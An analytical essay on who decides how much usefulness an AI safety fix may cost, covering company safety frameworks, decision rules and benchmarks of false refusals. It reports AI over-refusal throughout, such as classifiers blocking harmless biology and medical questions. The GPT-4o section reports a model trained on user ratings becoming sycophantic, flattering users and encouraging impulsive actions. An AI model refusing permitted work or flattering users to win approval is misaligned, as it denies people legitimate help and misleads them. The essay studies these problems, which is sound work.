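# Who Decides How Much Performance a Safety Fix May Cost, and How

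## What counts as an acceptable loss, and four rules for deciding

A safety fix, or safety patch, is a change to a product already built or in use that is meant to reduce harm or misuse. Such changes often make the product worse at something. For example, an AI model may start refusing questions it used to answer, or a computer may slow down. Somebody then has to decide how much of that loss to accept. The problem is older than modern AI. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called acceptable-risk decisions an essential step in managing technology. The guide dealt with how much danger to live with, while a safety fix requires a related decision about how much performance to give up to reduce danger.

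The loss is a capability regression, a drop in useful performance that a change causes. Examples include new refusals of harmless requests, lower task scores, delay and added cost. The regression limit is the largest regression that a decision-maker will accept in exchange for a safety fix.

For example, when Anthropic redeployed its AI model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it introduced a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The classifier is the safety fix, and the extra flags are the capability regression. The regression limit would be the largest increase in such flags that Anthropic was willing to accept.

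If a patch stops one program from reading another's secrets but its extra checks slow the processor down, the limit might be a 2% slowdown. If a manufacturer reprograms a diesel engine to emit less of an air pollutant and the car then burns more fuel, the limit might be 3% more fuel per kilometre.

A regression only exists relative to some earlier or alternative version, so a limit on regressions needs a stated baseline. *Reporting regressions*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of many operating systems), counts something as a regression if it ran fine on one version and works worse, or not at all, on a newer one built with a similar configuration. For an AI model, the baseline could be last month's release or the same model with its safeguards switched off, and the two can give quite different figures for the same fix.

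### Danger thresholds are something else

The many thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are danger thresholds, levels of hazardous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. Readers often mistake them for regression limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists danger thresholds first among the features the policies share.

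OpenAI defines two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the Critical level. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed a year later that it remains the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security controls.

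Other developers use different names. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "capability", which means dangerous ability in a danger threshold and useful ability in a capability regression. A company measures dangerous ability to find out whether it needs safeguards, and useful ability to find out how much its safeguards have reduced it. If a model crosses a danger threshold, it needs more protection. If a fix exceeds a regression limit, engineers rework it to make it lighter or more precise.

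Under OpenAI's framework, the company also chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must meet. The framework gives no figure for how much usefulness a safeguard may take away. The closest passage says that members of the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards to the company's top management, should strive for steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". So when OpenAI announces that a model has reached High, users can expect some loss of usefulness but can't tell how large a loss the company would tolerate.

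### False positives and false negatives

A classifier can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. In the examples that follow, false positives are the capability regression and false negatives are the remaining danger.

Both errors occur because harmful and harmless requests can look alike. Biology is a hard case, as Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and a sophisticated attacker can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. So for a given classifier, a stricter setting catches more attacks but also more vaccine researchers. A better classifier can reduce this conflict by separating the two groups more accurately, but developing one takes time.

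Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that its classifier blocks out of caution even though they are very probably harmless. At Fable 5's launch, the company made this margin so wide that the classifier caught almost all questions about biology. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but went ahead because misuse could be catastrophic. To reduce the loss, it used a fallback that sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

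Anyone who sets a regression limit as a percentage has to say what it is a percentage of, because the size of such a loss depends a good deal on the denominator. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked nearly everything in biology, but Anthropic reported that across all subjects they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A biologist would have lost much more of the product's usefulness than a novelist.

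### Four rules applied to one example

Suppose a company uses a classifier in its AI service, and its engineers offer two replacements, fix A and fix B. Ten of every million requests are attacks. The figures are invented.

| | Current system | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks let through, per million requests | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
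| Harmless requests refused, per million (rounded) | 2,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 |

Attacks are so rare here that nearly everyone who is refused is innocent, whichever system the company picks. Under fix A, the classifier blocks about 6,009 requests in a million, of which 9 are attacks.

#### A cap on the loss

Under this rule, the decision-maker first sets the regression limit, then chooses the safest fix that stays within it. Suppose the limit is a rise of 0.5 percentage points in refusals of harmless requests. Fix A adds 0.4 points and Fix B adds 2.0, so only A qualifies and the company installs it. Drug trials use a similar limit called the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effect at which a new treatment still counts as acceptable.

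A cap is easy to announce and check. If the company applies it to the combined loss from all fixes, it also protects users from a gradual build-up of restrictions. But a cap ignores how much harm a fix would prevent. Under this one, the company would reject fix B whether an attack would produce an offensive poem or cause an epidemic.

#### A required safety level, met at the least cost

The decision-maker can instead set the required level of protection first, then choose the fix that meets it with the smallest loss of performance. If the company must stop 95% of attacks, only fix B qualifies. If it had to stop only 85%, both fixes would qualify, and the company would choose A because it reduces performance less.

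OpenAI's framework roughly follows this rule, since it sets efficacy thresholds and prefers the least disruptive measures that meet them. The rule suits dangers that nobody is willing to trade against convenience, but it doesn't limit the loss. If the only fix that stopped 95% of attacks also made the model refuse half of all harmless requests, the rule would still select it, and the only alternative would be to keep the product off the market. Anthropic faced something close to that choice with Fable 5. By its own estimate, waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months, so it released the model with the crude one.

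#### No loss allowed

The best-known rule of this sort is the first rule of Linux kernel development, "We don't cause regressions." Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, enforces it himself. According to his account in the Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, he introduced it because developers kept fixing one thing and breaking another, and users could not trust the result. Safety is another argument for the rule, because people who fear that an update will break something stay on old versions, which have known security holes. Torvalds has little patience with security developers who disagree. In 2021 he told them that "not working" is a security failure, not a success.

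In the example, this rule excludes both fixes, so the company keeps the current system and four attacks in ten still get through. The benefit to the company is pressure on its engineers to find a fix that leaves users no worse off, and the kernel's history suggests that they sometimes can. When the kernel's developers found that certain numbers in a status file leaked sensitive information, they replaced the numbers with zeroes so that programs that read the file kept working. They may also ship a disruptive security feature switched off by default and let users turn it on.

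Even this rule allows some losses. The kernel's developers treat a slowdown as a regression only if it is significant. A 5% slowdown on a micro-benchmark, a test of one narrow operation, is unlikely to qualify unless it also shifts a broad benchmark by more than 1%, so the rule in effect includes a small cap. Torvalds also allows very few exceptions. In January 2026 he said the main one was a fundamental and gaping security hole that developers could not close while keeping the user's case working. The developers accept such a fix as the lesser evil, which means they weigh its benefit against the loss.

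#### Weighing benefit against cost

Under the fourth rule, the company makes that judgement openly every time. To weigh attacks and refusals in a common unit, it has to state how many refusals of harmless requests are as bad as one successful attack. Call that number *w*. Per million requests, fix A stops 3 more attacks than the current system and causes 4,000 more refusals, so its net benefit is 3*w* − 4,000. Fix B stops 3.9 more attacks than the current system and causes 20,000 more refusals, so its net benefit is 3.9*w* − 20,000.

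If one attack counts as 2,000 refusals, A scores 2,000 and B scores −12,200, so A is better and B is worse than doing nothing. If one attack counts as 20,000 refusals, A scores 56,000 and B scores 58,000, so B is slightly better. By the same formulas, the company should keep what it has if one attack counts as fewer than about 1,330 refusals, choose A between there and about 17,800, and choose B above that.

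The number of attacks matters as much as the weight. With 100 attacks in a million requests instead of 10, B would win narrowly even at a weight of 2,000, because multiplying the attacks by ten has the same effect as multiplying the weight by ten. A company that does not know how often people attack its product cannot apply this rule with much confidence.

British safety law weighs cost against risk but favours safety. Since *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a coal mine operator, an employer may reject a practicable safety measure as unreasonable only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that the courts have given no authoritative list of factors for judging this, and that the tolerable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the risk. At the earlier weight of 2,000,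 fix B adds 20,000 refusals to the current system's total for a benefit worth 7,800, a ratio of about 2.6. Compared with fix A, it adds 16,000 refusals for an extra benefit worth 1,800, a ratio of nearly 9. An ordinary weighing rule rejects B on either comparison, but under gross disproportion a regulator might insist on B using the first and excuse the company using the second.

AI companies also weigh benefits against risks, mostly without numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain in regular risk reports whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Google DeepMind wants its protections to be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Both companies are judging a whole model rather than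 the performance lost to a single fix, but the reasoning is of the same kind.

Testing can show that fix A stops 90% of attacks, but not how many frustrated users equal one attack. People will probably answer that question differently, since the users who meet the refusals may not be the people an attack would hurt. Fischhoff (1994) argued in *Acceptable Risk* that nobody should judge a technology's risks without considering its benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed to those risks. On that view, a company's product team is poorly placed to choose *w* alone.

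The choice of rule, and then of *w*, can determine which system wins. In the example, A, B and the system already in place each won under some choices, although the test results for A and B never changed. If the engineers know roughly how effective their candidate fixes will be and how much each will reduce performance, whoever picks the rule and the weight can settle the outcome before anyone runs a test.

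## Who decides inside AI companies, and on what evidence

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a few top executives decide how much performance to give up for a safety fix. The companies' safety frameworks, the public policies that define danger thresholds, also specify who gathers the evidence about a model's safeguards, who judges it and who is told the result. These frameworks cover only extreme dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, is reserved for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Routine chatbot updates go through a less formal review. The best public account of such a review concerns an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that went wrong in April 2025.

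### Who recommends and who decides

When an OpenAI model reaches a danger threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

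So the group that studies the evidence most closely cannot stop a release by itself. OpenAI (2025) described the same roles in an update on its voluntary commitments for that year's Paris AI summit, saying that the group advises and the committee oversees major releases. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

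Anthropic puts the evidence in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it goes ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

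Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, normally learn of the executives' decision after it is made. But if the decision rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, both must approve the Risk Report. This adds a check on one of the arguments a company might use to relax its safeguards. The board also approves changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust.

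Google DeepMind has relied more on committees. The February 2025 version of its framework required a corporate governance body to approve the written safety case for any model past a danger threshold before the model's general release. It named three internal councils as examples of bodies that could review the company's response when a model reached a threshold.

### Who else sees the evidence

Employees at both companies can see some of the reasoning. OpenAI's staff may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic promises the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest of its staff with ordinary clearance. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised all of them the full report, but it decided some details had become too sensitive to share so widely. Anthropic's employees can also report suspected breaches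 of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports.

Governments can intervene in a release, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but most other outsiders can only comment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Anthropic must carry out any review the Trust requests, but the review may be private. An outside review is also required, even without a request, if the report covers a model able to automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits so much that an independent researcher could not judge the report's conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to publish comments, so they will usually comment after the executives have made their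 decision.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its section on misaligned AI. An outside review of one section, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November, three months after the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other confidential data, and kept the right to redact non-public information from the review.

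Executives can also go further than a framework requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Customers waiting for a new model lose more from a pause than they would from almost any classifier.

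OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required the company to halt further development at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

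The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An advisory group depends on evidence from the people who run the tests, so reorganising those staff could weaken the process even if the framework stayed the same.

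### Whether the frameworks limit the loss

Anthropic's current policy sets no numerical limit on regressions. Neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

Anthropic sets a minimum for protection against chemical and biological weapons. It promises classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, and continual testing for ways around them. This resembles the rule of fixing a safety level first and then meeting it with the least loss of performance. Trusted users can receive exemptions from the classifiers, so a vetted vaccine laboratory can avoid much of that loss. For everyone else, the policy does not limit how many harmless requests the classifiers may block.

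The overhead of a safeguard sometimes becomes public without any limit to compare it with. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a substantial capability regression in the form of added cost, although the company bears it initially. A reader can't tell whether 20% was well below the most OpenAI's executives would accept or close to it.

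### How an outside study scored the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and for governing that process. They adapted the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and published each company's score on every criterion with supporting quotations and their reasons.

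Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51%. The gap between the best existing practice and the median was largest in governance, at 75% compared with 20%. Governance reforms may be easier to borrow from other industries than methods for measuring AI risks, many of which researchers are still developing.

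Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. The study's standard was a tolerance stated as a probability and a severity, such as a hypothetical limit of a one in 100,000 chance per year that a company's model contributes to an attack killing a thousand people. The frameworks instead tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets an implicit one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can hardly examine it.

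The same argument applies to lost performance. A company that installs one classifier and rejects a stricter one reveals something about how much loss it will accept, but only to people who know about both options. Anyone weighing the remaining danger against the lost usefulness needs a figure for each.

Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The vagueness may have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but the researchers judged it unclear what would count as a violation.

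The scores should be read with caution because a company may do more or less than its framework promises, and the study credited commitments without grading their quality. The scoring involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. The percentages do not describe the current texts, because Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI issued a new governance framework in May, both after the study. But OpenAI's new document still contains the kind of wording that troubled the researchers, referring to "acceptable" levels of risk and "holistic judgment" without giving a maximum probability of harm.

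### Risk acceptance under the EU code

That document takes much of its structure from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. One required part is a risk acceptance determination, a reasoned decision on whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. METR (2025) included a section for this decision in a template framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter.

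To decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, a company defines tiers of risk and compares the model with them, allowing a margin for error that the code calls a safety margin. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. This margin covers uncertainty about how dangerous the model is, so it differs from the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers.

OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control. Its approach to a fourth danger, large-scale manipulation, is still exploratory. As a safety margin, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable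 conditions that would undermine the conclusion. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the process for the EU.

These legal duties cover smaller harms than OpenAI's own framework does, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The company's acceptance test concerns the remaining risk. The company says safeguards should be "proportionate to the level of risk", but its framework includes no test of how much usefulness they may remove.

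### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows in outline how people argue over a release when the evidence conflicts, which none of the frameworks does. The update combined several intended improvements to the model behind ChatGPT, including better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. Although it was not a safety fix, it is relevant here because the reviewers had to weigh the update's measured popularity against a harm they had not measured.

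According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could harm users' mental health and make them emotionally over-reliant on the product.

The cause was probably how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI initially concluded that its changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

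The finished update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Could it block the launch? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared test sets | Not designated as blocking | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Not designated as blocking | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
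| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | Did not block it |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users, compared with the existing version | Not designated as blocking | Users seemed to like it |

The only checks that could formally block a launch therefore mostly covered a different kind of harm. OpenAI had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The expert testers had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

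OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experienced people. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, because a manager who holds back a popular product would struggle to justify that to colleagues by saying "it feels slightly off" when all the metrics look good.

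However, the numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures of success. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, it would also have earned good ratings in the test. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on those ratings, which was a reason to give them more weight.

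OpenAI's account does not name the person or committee that made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have had no formal part in it, since the Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI could therefore release a changed product to millions of people without putting it through the process of recommendation, decision and oversight that it had published ten days earlier.

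OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. A full rollback removes the useful parts of an update along with the harmful ones.

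OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and A/B test results were good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little about this update beforehand because it expected only minor effects.

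The commitment to block on qualitative evidence addresses the central failure, but it leaves the decision-maker much discretion. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how serious their concern must be, or who may overrule them.

An A/B test of a safety fix would probably err in the other direction, because it would measure the annoyance to users quite accurately but provide almost no evidence about the protection. In the invented example from the previous section, ten requests in every million are attacks. If the company tries fix A on 100,000 requests, it can expect about 600 refusals of harmless requests, compared with 200 under the current system, and its users' ratings may well fall. But it can expect only one attack, which is too few to show that fix A raises the chance of stopping an attack from 60% to 90%.

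## Measuring what a safety fix costs

An A/B test gives a company a fair idea of how much a safety fix annoys its users, but the fix can also reduce performance in other ways. Developers and outside testers also count refusals in live traffic, ask the model harmless questions that sound dangerous, run task benchmarks, and record delay and computing cost. These methods can give very different figures for the same fix. The fullest evidence comes from Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic released it with classifiers against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that were strict enough for outsiders to measure their effect.

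### Refusals in live traffic

A company can use its own logs to calculate the share of requests that its safety classifier blocks. This share reflects what people actually ask, but it doesn't separate harmless requests from attacks, so someone has to read a sample of the blocked requests to judge which were harmless. It also leaves out people who have stopped using the product. If biologists switched to another product after a few refusals, the share would fall even though the classifier was no more accurate.

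The figure also depends heavily on whether interruptions are counted per request or per session. Suppose a classifier blocks 0.1% of requests, each independently. A session of *n* requests has a 0.999^*n* chance of passing without a block, so the chance of at least one interruption is 4.9% for 50 requests and 39% for 500. Someone who asks a few questions a day would hardly notice this classifier, while a programmer whose AI agent sends 500 requests per job would see about two jobs in five interrupted.

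Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, is hard to interpret for the same reason. By this formula, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.1% of requests if each session has 50 requests, and about 1% if each has five.

In practice, blocks are not independent, because a programmer working on a security tool will send many similar requests in a row. The product's design can add to this clustering. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes "sticky routing", which sends later turns of a conversation straight to the fallback model even though no classifier has blocked them. If the affected 0.1% of requests came in runs of ten, they would interrupt only about 0.5% of 50-request sessions, but each of those sessions would lose about ten answers from the better model.

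Outside testers usually count tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch and found that it fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks across the company's ten-test index. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the share was 9%. Neither figure contradicts Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sessions rather than tasks and these tests contain far more science than ordinary use does.

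An average over all users can also hide a group for whom the product has almost stopped working. Suppose biology students send 1% of a service's requests, and its classifier blocks 95% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall block rate is then about 1%. A manager who watched only that number would have no reason to suspect that the product had become almost useless to biology students.

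An individual tester ran 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The blocked questions came from four subjects: all 15 in school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. The classifier blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

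The test is too small to show that the classifier was really stricter with school biology than with virology. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The tester also took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and chose several subjects because they were close to biology, so the overall 36% does not estimate the rate for any real group of users. The results also describe the classifier at a single moment. Still, the 15 blocks out of 15 in school biology fit Anthropic's account of how broadly it had set the classifier at launch.

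### Harmless questions that sound alarming

Live traffic differs between companies, so researchers compare models on fixed sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

The first test set dedicated to false refusals was XSTest, 250 handwritten safe prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest showed that oversensitivity to particular words was a main cause of false refusals, and OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Both sets are now of little use for testing leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on thousands of prompts from public test sets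 and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, meaning that they leave little room to tell good models from better ones.

Newer sets focus on a single field or type of input. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) covers protein design. Each of its 47 bundles contains three versions of one task that differ only in the biological target. In one bundle, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. Because the rest of the task stays the same, a difference in refusals must come mainly from the target.

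Refusal rates on these prompts ran from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. Weidener and colleagues argue that the refusal rate alone is a poor way to rank models. They prefer Youden's J, which here is roughly the refusal rate on the riskiest targets minus the rate on the benign ones. A model that refused everything or nothing would score 0. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests, so its extra refusals added no measurable protection on this test. One weakness of J is that it counts every refusal on the riskiest targets as correct, even though some of those requests could come from legitimate scientists who study toxins.

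*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) compares routine research tasks with threats that experts wrote to avoid obvious warning words. Models refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threats. When the tasks came as ordinary requests, the models refused legitimate research more often than threats. The benchmark also records whether the provider's filter blocked a request or the model declined it, so engineers can tell which of the two to repair.

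Other test sets reveal losses that typed questions about biology would miss. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of queries that only seemed harmful. In the criminal-law study, small models refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority, so a court employee who explained why they were asking could get less help than one who didn't.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to refuse more harmless requests to be safe. *OR-Bench* reported that safer models tended to over-refuse more. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with publicly available weights and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B's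 rates were 40.7% and 11.7%. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, also suggests that models can refuse more of the dangerous requests without refusing more biology requests in general.

Comparisons between models mix good engineering with bad, however, so they don't show that a company could tighten its existing classifier at no cost.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found that a model's average refusal rate can be much lower than its rate for prompts about one group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts on a test of hate speech, but 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one example, a related model refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

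A company can't use any of these test sets to work out how many of its users will be refused, because the prompts were chosen to be difficult for models. A 20% refusal rate on a test set might correspond to refusing 2% of real requests or almost none.

### Task benchmarks and Claude Fable 5

To measure how much safeguards affect a model's ability to get work done, testers would ideally run the same benchmark tasks with the safeguards on and off and compare the scores. Anthropic could do this because Claude Mythos 5, which it did not release publicly, uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the additional guardrails. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised Anthropic's technical report, Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on most coding tests. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and fell back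 to Opus 4.8.

Outsiders could not switch the safeguards off, so they had to decide how to score a blocked question. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), from the independent testing company Vals AI, reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%. That moved the model from 2nd place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The safeguards were on in both cases, so the 38-point gap shows how much Opus 4.8's answers raised the score. It does not show what Fable 5 would have scored without safeguards.

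Across Vals AI's general index, the same change of scoring cost only about 0.2 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) used a third method, scoring the model only on the questions it answered. They ran eight biomedical tests on Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5. The table gives their results for the four text-based tests.

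| Test | Questions Fable 5 refused | Fable 5's score, refusals counted as failures | Fable 5's score on answered questions | Opus 4.8's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exams) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| RareBench (rare diseases, first diagnosis correct) | 99.4% | 0.4% | Only 6 answers to score | 27.4% |

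Counting refusals as failures can make Anthropic's newest model appear to know less medicine than its predecessor. Leaving refusals out can overstate a model's knowledge, because the remaining questions may be easier. On MedQA, Fable 5 would have scored 79.7% if it had answered all 222 refused questions wrongly, and 97.2% if it had answered them all correctly. Its score without refusals would probably be near the top of that range, because the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused.

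Okonkwo and colleagues expected refused questions to reach Opus 4.8, based on Anthropic's description of the fallback, and were puzzled when none did. This was probably because they used the programming interface, where testers had to turn the fallback on, whereas in Anthropic's own apps it was automatic. Two customers paying for the same model could therefore lose very different amounts of usefulness, with one getting a weaker answer and the other getting no answer.

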